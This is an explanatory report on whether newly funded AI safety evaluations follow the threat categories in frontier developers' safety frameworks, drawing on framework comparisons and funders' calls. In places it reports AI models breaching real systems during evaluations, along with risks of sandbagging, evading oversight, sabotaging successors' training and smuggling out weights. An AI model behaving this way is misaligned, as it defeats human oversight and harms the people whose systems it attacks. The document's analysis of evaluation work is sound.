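# Do newly funded AI safety evaluations follow the leading developers' threat categories?

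## What threat categories are and who pays for evaluations

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what harm could come of it. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run many such tests themselves. Since about 2023 they have also paid outside groups to build and run them, as have governments and charitable foundations. Outside testing is appealing because a company has reasons to interpret tests of its own product favourably. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, counted third-party evaluation among the key ways to make the industry more transparent. Someone has to decide which harms to test for, and the leading developers already have lists of the dangers they watch, centred on weapons, cyberattacks and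 autonomous AI. The worry is that newly funded evaluators work through the same lists and leave other harms unmeasured.

### What an evaluation measures

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their "safety properties, capabilities and risks". The two most common methods are benchmarking, in which the evaluator scores a model's answers to a standard set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get the model to do something it should refuse. The American foundation Open Philanthropy invited applications for capability evaluations until April 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A task is a single problem, a benchmark is a standard set of tasks for repeated use, and an evaluation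 is the whole process, including how the evaluator picks the tasks. On this usage, choosing which harm to test for is part of the evaluation, and the evaluator does it before any benchmark exists.

Accuracy and bias tests are the familiar kinds of evaluation. GSM8K measures accuracy with school-level arithmetic word problems. BBQ, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists among the well-known benchmarks, measures bias with questions about people from different social groups, and its score reflects how often the model relies on a stereotype. In both tests, a wrong answer is a small example of the fault being measured.

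A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something severely harmful. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential statement of the idea, distinguishes it from alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation indicates a greater capacity for harm. Because running a real attack would be unethical, evaluators test a stand-in. In Cybench, for instance, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden token, and the hardest exercises take people days. Another design, the uplift trial, compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

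The argument linking a stand-in to the danger it represents is often weak. Open Philanthropy described Cybench as measuring only a precursor of catastrophic cyber ability. In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, a 2024 call for outside proposals, Anthropic conceded that when models had scored highly on safety tests, experts had mostly decided that the scores were no cause for alarm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends that evaluators work from realistic risk scenarios, make clear how hard the test is relative to the level of ability that matters, and fit the scoring to the decision it will inform. To do this, evaluators need an account of the danger before they write any tasks.

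### Threat categories and threat models

A threat category is a broad heading under which a developer, funder or law groups dangers. Examples are cyber, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Harmful manipulation, which some documents call persuasion, means using a model to change beliefs or behaviour at scale in harmful ways.

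A threat model is a specific account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and to whom. A threat category, such as "cyber", covers many threat models. In one of them, a small criminal group uses an AI model to disable a hospital network. The group could find a server that the hospital has not updated, use code written by the model to break into it, and then lock the machines that hold patient records, forcing the hospital to turn ambulances away. An evaluator can ask which of these steps the group could not manage alone, and test the model on that one. If the attacker were a state intelligence service, the category would stay the same, but the test would have to change because the service already employs people who can write the code.

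The field uses the term "threat model" loosely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a table of "covered threat models" with entries as broad as "Cybersecurity" and "Loss of Control", which are categories by the definitions above. The distinction matters when comparing lists, because two organisations can agree on every heading while having different attackers and victims in mind, and a harm can go untested inside a category that everyone covers.

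### What a framework does and what a call does

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Sixteen companies committed to the practice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

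A developer usually chooses its threat categories, works out threat models within them, and derives capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. The developer then evaluates its models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company has to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) more closely and limit what users can extract from it. Most frameworks also commit the company to hold back the release if those protections are not ready. Three of the twelve frameworks had no capability thresholds. Where a framework does set thresholds, it creates demand for evaluations of particular capabilities, because the company needs to know whether its model has crossed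 them.

A call for proposals is a funder's public invitation to apply for money. It includes a priority list, which names the topics the funder wants to support, and criteria for judging applications. Tenders for contracts and bounties for finished work have priority lists too. Under Open Philanthropy's call, a team that wanted to measure one of the named capabilities could go straight to designing its benchmark, while a team with another capability in mind had to supply a specific threat model showing that the capability was necessary for a global catastrophe. Applicants first filled in a form meant to take an hour at most. Those who passed that stage wrote a full proposal, and those who got further talked to a grant investigator, with a chance to "clarify and evolve" the project. Anthropic offered selected applicants guidance from its own technical teams to help shape their evaluations.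 A funder can therefore influence the subject of an evaluation before anyone applies, when it picks the winners, and in later conversations, which leave the least public record.

### How money reaches an outside evaluator

The most direct route is a company grant. In its 2024 call, Anthropic offered to pay third parties for evaluations and gave high priority to those that would measure the safety levels in its own framework, so the same company wrote the list, provided the money and would probably use the tests. Companies also buy assessments of themselves. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company brought in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, and each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic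 will pay for the work directly, though the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, liken such arrangements to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. This comparison concerns lenient verdicts, but a company that pays for evaluations could also choose what they cover, even if the verdicts are harsh.

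In a pooled industry fund, several companies pay into one pot. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 and has a little over $10 million in total commitments. The fund's backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropic partners, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum, an association founded by those four companies, has managed the money since June 2025, when the fund's first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. Kalkar and colleagues also favour pooling, but with compulsory fees and an administrator in whose governance the companies have no part.

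Public money comes as contracts or grants. With a contract, the buyer sets the subject before anyone bids. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, offered €9,080,000 in six lots, five of which each covered one kind of risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models among the consortium's deliverables. A grant usually leaves the applicant more room. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research within the institute's remit, and it particularly welcomes proposals in its priority areas. The UK government gave the programme's total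 as £5 million.

Foundation grants have had more influence than their publicity suggests. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, first called for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023, and several of the benchmarks it funded were later used to test frontier models before release. The British and American government institutes used Cybench and the biology benchmark LAB-Bench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Critics doubt that this funding is as separate from the companies as it looks. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public can trust evaluators with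 such ties. Showing whether the ties changed what any group chose to test would take other evidence.

The funding routes also overlap. SecureBio (2026), an evaluator of biological risks, belongs to FAR.AI's consortium and had earlier won an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI has paid into The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the AI Security Institute. Such groups are often incumbents, meaning the leading developers and the few evaluation groups that already work closely with them. METR is a clear case, because a METR team has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October 2026. A new entrant is a group that starts building evaluations because a grant, contract or prize pays for the work.

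Evaluators need more than money. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over design (who decides what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the funding, computing power, data and access to models). In their small sample of twelve African evaluation projects, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The scheme counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the evaluator controls the money for the funded period, but the funder may have restricted the grant to a particular subject.

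### The argument in five premises

Kalkar and colleagues warn that a focus on catastrophic risk puts a "developer-defined evaluation agenda" ahead of harms that are already common. They have in mind laws that would license independent verifiers. Applied to grants and contracts, the complaint becomes an argument in five steps:

1. The leading developers' lists of threats are alike.
2. The funders' priority lists match the developers' lists.
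3. Steering causes the match: without the funder's call, the evaluators would have studied something else.
4. Harms outside the lists therefore lack evaluators.
5. Funders should therefore spread their money differently.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The only strict dependence is that if the lists do not match, there is no match for steering to explain.

It is easiest to check whether the developers' lists are alike, because the frameworks are public. The answer depends on how finely the reader divides the categories, since lists that agree on "cyber" may differ once they specify the attackers and victims. Overlap is the share of two lists, or of a set of grants, that falls in the same threat categories at one time. Convergence is growth in overlap over time, so a claim of convergence requires comparing dated versions of the documents.

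Awards are better evidence of a funder's priorities than calls and tenders, because a funder can name six topics and give nearly all its money to two. Award records often lack detail, however. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for example, names eleven recipients and their projects, chosen from over 100 proposals in late 2025, but gives only a combined total of more than $5 million.

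Steering is much harder to establish, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a university laboratory has studied hospital security for years and writes its first test of an AI model when a cyber call offers to pay. The call made the test possible, but the laboratory chose the subject based on its own interests. The AI Security Institute asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", and this laboratory could truthfully say that its test meets that condition. Developers' and funders' lists can also match because both groups read the same research on threats. Better evidence would be what grantees worked on before the call, what rejected applicants did next, and which list came first.

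A coverage gap is a harm that no evaluation adequately examines. Finding one requires surveying the whole field, including evaluations that no AI safety funder paid for, because universities or the industries that use the models may be evaluating a harm that is missing from every framework. A gap can also exist for reasons unrelated to the frameworks' threat categories, for instance because nobody yet knows how to measure the harm.

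The recommendation to spread money differently depends partly on a value judgement. It requires estimates of how severe and likely each harm is, and of what one more grant would achieve in each area. A funder could accept that its money steers evaluators and leaves gaps, and still spend most of it on evaluating biological weapons risks because it thinks they are the gravest danger. Another might have good reason to spread its money more widely even if no evaluator had ever changed topics to get a grant.

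## The threat categories in developers' safety frameworks

The first premise is that the leading developers list similar threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison from December 2025, is the most useful check on this premise because it records which threats each of the twelve published frameworks covered. The table below condenses METR's entries into five columns.

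| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research or loss of control | Manipulation | Unlawful discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | yes | yes | AI research | | |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | AI research | | |
| Cohere | | malware only | | | yes |
| G42 | yes | yes | | | |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | AI research, misalignment | yes | |
| Magic | yes | yes | AI research, self-replication | | |
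| Meta | yes | yes | | | |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | autonomy, including AI research | | |
| Naver | yes | | loss of control | | |
| NVIDIA | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | AI self-improvement | | |
| xAI | yes | yes | loss of control | | |
| Total | 11 | 10 (11 with malware) | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Eleven of the twelve developers covered biological weapons; Cohere did not. Ten covered cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's entry for malware counts. The third column combines two dangers that the frameworks connect, automated AI research and loss of control. The fear is that if AI does the work of building better AI, development will move faster than people can oversee it. Six developers named automated research. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, named loss of control instead. The developers agreed little on threats outside these three columns.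 Two covered manipulation and two covered unlawful discrimination.

The agreement is closer among the nine frameworks that have capability thresholds, which exclude Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. All nine covered both biological weapons and cyberattack. Meta's and that of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, covered only those two categories, while the other seven also covered automated research or loss of control. Of the nine, only Google DeepMind's covered manipulation, and none covered discrimination. The frameworks therefore called for a narrower range of tests than the totals suggest.

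Cohere and NVIDIA are the main exceptions. METR observes that both emphasise domain-specific risks and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere, which sells language models mainly to businesses, listed malware, child sexual exploitation, outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and insecure code. Ordinary models can already contribute to any of these. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases models, listed the usual weapons and cyber threats together with persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Which of its categories apply depends on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. So a developer can include everyday harms in a safety framework. But neither of these frameworks has capability thresholds, so a bad result on a discrimination test would not trigger stronger safeguards, as crossing a threshold does in other frameworks.

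This count treats all entries as equal, although some are much firmer than others. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, listed biological weapons only as a "potential" concern, and G42 described its two categories as an initial list. The twelve developers also didn't reach their lists independently, since later documents cite earlier ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing categories, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum among its influences. The reason the lists agree doesn't matter for the first premise, but it does matter if someone takes the presence of biological weapons on eleven of the twelve lists as proof that they are the gravest danger. Eleven companies that read one another's policies provide much less evidence of that than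 eleven separate investigations would.

For biological weapons, the developers' frameworks mostly share threat models as well as a category heading. In the thresholds METR quotes, six developers (Anthropic, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) describe much the same two situations. In one, a person with little training gets help making a known agent. In the other, someone, usually an expert or a well-funded group, gets help designing a new and more dangerous one. Magic's threshold, for example, is a model with which a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent or an expert could make a novel biological threat. Meta adds an intermediate case, in which a skilled and well-resourced group produces a known high-impact agent. Google DeepMind is the exception, with a threshold that depends on how much extra harm actors with low to medium resources could cause, whether the agent is known or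 new.

### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2026

METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both since replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The lists below come from these three documents.

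| Threat | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | two thresholds | one critical level, one tracked level | High and Critical thresholds |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | no threshold | covered by the CBRN levels | research category, no threshold |
| Cyberattack | no threshold | one critical level | High and Critical thresholds |
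| Automated AI research | one threshold | two critical levels | High and Critical thresholds |
| Misaligned AI | one threshold | one tracked level | research categories, no threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | no threshold | one critical level, exploratory | not covered |

The companies use different names for their thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches a Critical threshold. It also has research categories, which it studies but has not set thresholds for. Google's critical levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. Its lower tracked levels, added in version 3.1, cover harm that is significant but not severe.

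Only chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research have a threshold in all three documents. METR found cyberattack in all three frameworks in 2025, but now only Google and OpenAI have a threshold for it. Anthropic also narrowed CBRN to chemical and biological weapons. Both changes probably came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, because the notes on later versions do not mention them. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and gave its reasons for the rewrite in a separate post, but the policy does not explain either change.

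Cyberattacks are still a danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. Anthropic's policy leaves some room for the missing categories, because Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on its models and the policy's threat models are only the minimum that each report must cover. The policy's threshold for automated research also mentions weapons development as a field in which fast progress could threaten international security, although for now Anthropic evaluates only research on AI itself. But the policy sets no threshold at which a cyber evaluation result would change Anthropic's behaviour.

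Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known agents and a higher one for novel agents. The lower one is essentially the threshold from the older policy, restricted to chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that could help novices make known agents. Its Critical threshold covers models that could help an expert make a novel agent, or that could carry out the whole process without a person when connected to laboratory tools.

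The frameworks differ more in their baselines than in the attackers they consider. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. Google uses a baseline without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests a baseline in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. An uplift trial whose control group has a search engine would fit OpenAI's and Google's thresholds. To fit Anthropic's higher threshold, the control group would need a 2023 chatbot, which could reduce the measured uplift.

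The three companies differ more on automated AI research, which each measures in its own way. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving each of the company's researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Google has one level for AI progress that accelerates substantially beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

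Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to increase further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Twice that pace would be an 81-fold gain, or two such years of progress in one. In July the company specified that the threshold has not been reached if progress stays level only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. OpenAI's High threshold measures the help researchers get, not the overall pace of progress, so a model could meet it while falling well short of Anthropic's. An outside evaluator's benchmark of research engineering could therefore support a finding under OpenAI's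 policy but leave the question open under Anthropic's.

Anthropic and OpenAI at first treated automated research as part of a broader concern with autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself to other servers and keep itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and demoted self-replication to a checkpoint that prompted further evaluation. Six months later OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category, kept self-improvement as a tracked danger and moved self-replication to the research categories. With these changes, the two companies' categories converged. The three companies have diverged on cyberattack, which one of them has dropped.

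The companies all worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, but they handle it differently. Anthropic's threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, and applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the problem first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Version 3.0 of Google's framework had a set of critical levels for misalignment. Version 3.1 replaced them with a tracked level, which a model reaches when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI divides the subject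 among several research categories, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards.

Google's tracked levels lower the severity threshold only within its existing categories, although Google writes that it may set tracked levels for other risks later. Its list differs from the others by including harmful manipulation. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

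OpenAI's list may be the next to change. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It had found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. OpenAI later said, in explaining how it was assessing Astra, that a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction.

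In its August announcement, OpenAI promised a new framework that would bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. The announcement gave no date for the framework and did not mention new threat categories. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assessed biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, the same three categories as in 2025. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattack and High for the other two, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it organised by stage, from research to internal use to public release, and not by threat.

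### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how a danger gets onto its list. It tracks a capability if the risk that the capability creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
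4. Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools available in about 2021, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

A danger has to meet all five criteria. Three examples show which kinds of harm meet them. OpenAI put the first on its list, but the verdicts on the other two come from applying the criteria and are not OpenAI's own findings.

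A pandemic agent that a novice makes with a model's help comfortably meets every criterion. The causal path is clear enough for OpenAI to divide it into five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring and growing the agent to formulating and releasing it. Experts can write questions about each stage and check whether the model gives useful answers. An outbreak could kill far more than thousands of people. The danger is net new because a novice with the tools of 2021 would probably have failed, and a transmissible disease spreads before anyone can contain it. Whoever wrote the criteria seems to have had a similar case in mind.

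Suppose that radiologists let AI read most of their scans. Over fifteen years they lose the ability to notice when it is wrong, and hospitals stop training people who could. There is a causal path to serious harm, because the AI could begin to miss a type of tumour without anyone catching the error. The harm could be severe if the same thing happened across medicine. Whether it is net new is arguable, because earlier automation also eroded skills, though perhaps not so widely. The harm is also difficult to measure. A capability test shows how well the model reads scans, but the harm depends on what happens to the doctors, and a model with a higher score might do more damage because doctors would trust it more. Measuring the effect would mean following radiologists for years, and OpenAI wants an answer before release. The scenario also fails the fifth criterion, at least in its early stages,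 because the loss is gradual and hospitals could bring back the training. It might pass later, when no one is left to teach, but by then a pre-release test would be of little use.

Discrimination in hiring fails for other reasons. Suppose thousands of employers screen applications with the same model, and it marks down people from one ethnic group. An evaluator can measure this in a day by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the names, and the path from the model to the harm is short. The problem is the definition of severity. If each victim lost $10,000 in earnings, the damage would reach $200 billion only after 20 million people were affected. It is also doubtful that the harm is net new, because employers discriminated long before 2021 without AI, although one model's bias operating at thousands of companies at once might count as new in scale. A rejected applicant feels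 the harm immediately, but any severe harm would build up over years, during which courts and employers could act.

The criteria exclude harms that accumulate slowly, that were already common, that people can put right, or that consist of many small injuries. They also exclude harms that nobody yet knows how to test for. Nuclear weapons are plainly severe enough to worry about, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. A harm excluded because it is hard to measure could return to the list if someone built a good test. OpenAI commits to developing evaluations for its research categories, alone or with partners, and an outside funder could also help. A new benchmark would not help a harm that was excluded because it is not severe enough.

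OpenAI sets a different bar for severity in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers its legal duties. That document includes risks of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Its categories follow the law and include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that it did not meet the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument entirely unpersuasive. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

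OpenAI also has some discretion in applying the criteria. It justifies tracking AI self-improvement by citing the risk of a rapid acceleration whose consequences would be severe but "hard-to-predict". That fear is reasonable, but it is less definite than the first criterion seems to require, since a causal path to an unpredictable harm is difficult to trace. If OpenAI read the criterion as generously for the radiologists, their case would be stronger, although it would still have to meet the fifth criterion. OpenAI calls its assessment of risks holistic, and it uses its own research as well as advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government.

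### How the developers account for the harms they leave out

All three companies say they address harms outside their frameworks in other ways. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. It forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and studies its models for bias and for effects on users' emotional well-being. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google says its framework complements broader responsibility practices that deal with other risks.

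These statements show that a company does not necessarily ignore a harm that its framework omits. Someone at OpenAI may well be running the hiring test with paired CVs. But a usage policy only tells customers what they may not do. That is useful against a political campaign that wants to deceive voters, but it does not protect the radiologists, who are using the product as intended. Research on societal impacts might detect their loss of skill, but a research finding does not require the company to act, whereas a threshold in a framework can. After the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

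The categories also affect which outside experts the companies bring in. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluators to test a model's tracked capabilities and the related safeguards when a release calls for deeper study. It makes no such provision for harms outside the framework. Anthropic's external reviewers examine its risk reports, which must cover the threat models in its policy, and the company wants reviewers with significant experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and propensities. A group with long experience studying hiring discrimination would have trouble qualifying, however good its tests were.

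## What company-backed funds ask evaluators to study

The developers' influence over outside evaluators should be easiest to see where they provide the funding. This section compares what the funds ask for with the three threat categories that most of the twelve frameworks shared in December 2025: biological and other CBRN weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research or loss of control. Harmful manipulation is treated as outside these categories because only two of the twelve frameworks covered it.

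### Anthropic's 2024 call

Anthropic sorted its 2024 call for third-party evaluations into three parts. It named the first, "AI Safety Level assessments", after the levels in its own framework, which determine how strictly the company must guard a model with given abilities. This part has six topics:

1. Cyberattack. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could help with, or carry out alone, the work of a sophisticated attacker: finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and moving on to other machines in the network.
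2. CBRN weapons. Tests should measure how much a model helps experts or non-experts make such weapons, and whether it can design new and more harmful ones.
3. Model autonomy. This covered AI research at the level of a junior, median or expert engineer, and also a model's ability to acquire money and computing power or smuggle out its own weights.
4. Other national security risks. Anthropic described no particular danger and asked applicants to bring their own threat models and metrics.
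5. Social manipulation, such as disinformation.
6. Misalignment, especially deception that gets round or sabotages an organisation's security.

Cyberattack, CBRN, autonomy and misalignment fall within the common categories. For CBRN, the two abilities Anthropic wanted to measure are also close to the two situations that six developers describe in their thresholds, so a team that took up this topic would have adopted the developers' threat model as well as their category.

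Manipulation doesn't fit the pattern. Anthropic put it under the safety levels, but in 2025 METR found no entry for it in Anthropic's framework, and the current policy has no threshold for it. The two obstacles Anthropic named were explaining how a more persuasive model makes the world more dangerous than it already is and isolating the model's own contribution. Anthropic was in effect offering to pay for work that might settle whether the danger belonged on the list. The national security topic can't be classified until somebody applies.

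The second part of the call covers "advanced capability and safety metrics". Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students, and capability tests in more languages, neither of which belongs to any threat category. It also wanted tests of the classifiers that screen a model's output for harmful material. These tests fall mostly within the threat categories, because Anthropic's examples were CBRN information and attempts to automate cyberattacks.

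The last item in this part, societal impacts, falls almost wholly outside the leading developers' threat categories. Anthropic listed harmful biases, discrimination, over-reliance, dependence, attachment, psychological influence, economic impacts and homogenisation. A study of radiologists who forget how to read scans would come under over-reliance, and one of biased CV screening under discrimination, so a team with either project could have applied. Anthropic described all three parts of the call as its highest priorities, so their order is not a formal ranking. But it gave cyberattack its own paragraph, with the stages of an attack and a suggested test format, while the eight societal harms shared a bullet point.

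The third part covers tools, which can be used for any category. Anthropic offered to fund software that lets subject experts build evaluations without writing code, test sets for checking models that grade other models, and participant networks for uplift trials with thousands of people.

The call ends with ten principles of good evaluation, two of which suit the common categories much better than the societal ones. One is that an evaluation should be hard enough to measure the abilities listed for ASL-3 or ASL-4, the levels of Anthropic's framework that were then ahead of its models, "and/or human-expert level behavior". The other is that a high score should ideally convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. A test of hiring bias fits neither principle well, because a model doesn't need expert ability to rate a job candidate lower because of their name, and a bad result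 wouldn't suggest a single major incident. Anthropic offered the principles as lessons from experience, not conditions of funding, so a reviewer could have set them aside for a societal project. But an applicant reading them would have had good reason to think that the company wanted other kinds of projects.

Anthropic's offer of advice supports the same conclusion. The company said its Frontier Red Team, Finetuning, Trust & Safety, and "other relevant teams" would help applicants refine their evaluations over several rounds.

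The call is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2024, but it doesn't show what the programme funded. It gives no total budget, closing date or list of recipients, and Anthropic promised only to review proposals as they came in. The invitation was still on the company's website in autumn 2026, but Anthropic may no longer have been reading applications.

Evaluators who did follow the list also saw it change, since Anthropic has demoted self-replication and now has no threshold for cyberattacks. A difficult cyber test would still be useful to OpenAI and Google, but less useful to Anthropic, which first asked for it.

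### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is a less direct route because both companies and philanthropists pay into it. The philanthropic donors are the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum does not give each donor's share.

In April 2024 the Fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the first money would go, without an open competition, to "solicited grantees", researchers the Fund had approached itself. They were to work on evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks, and only on models that companies had already deployed. For later open rounds, the Fund promised to prioritise work on identifying serious risks, assessing ways to address them, and putting protections in place.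 Those priorities contain no threat categories, so the Fund would have looked neutral if judged by them alone.

Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 *Latest from the FMF* describes two benchmarks completed earlier that year with the Fund's support. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Many include original photographs and microscope images. Nemesys Insights, a research company, wrote about 1,000 prompts that follow the steps of an attack with bacteria. Both benchmarks almost certainly came from the first round, since applications for the open calls closed only in January 2025. The update was about biology, so it doesn't show what share of the round went to other subjects.

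The Forum also funded a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices attempt a multi-step procedure at biosafety level 2 of 4, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. That comparison suits OpenAI's and Google's thresholds. A board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the findings before publication.

The open calls followed in late 2024. This table lists the examples the Fund gave.

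| Call | Example topics | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, November 2024 | hiding weapons work from normal oversight; using biological design software; helping with research and laboratory protocols; obtaining pathogens; removing dangerous knowledge from a model; making open models resist tampering | $600,000 |
| Cybersecurity, November 2024 | finding and exploiting flaws; uplift studies; phishing and other tricks played on people; forecasting AI's effect on attacks | $600,000 |
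| AI agents, December 2024 | identity systems for agents; tracking who changed an agent; unexpected behaviour; oversight of more autonomous systems; authenticating synthetic media | $500,000 |

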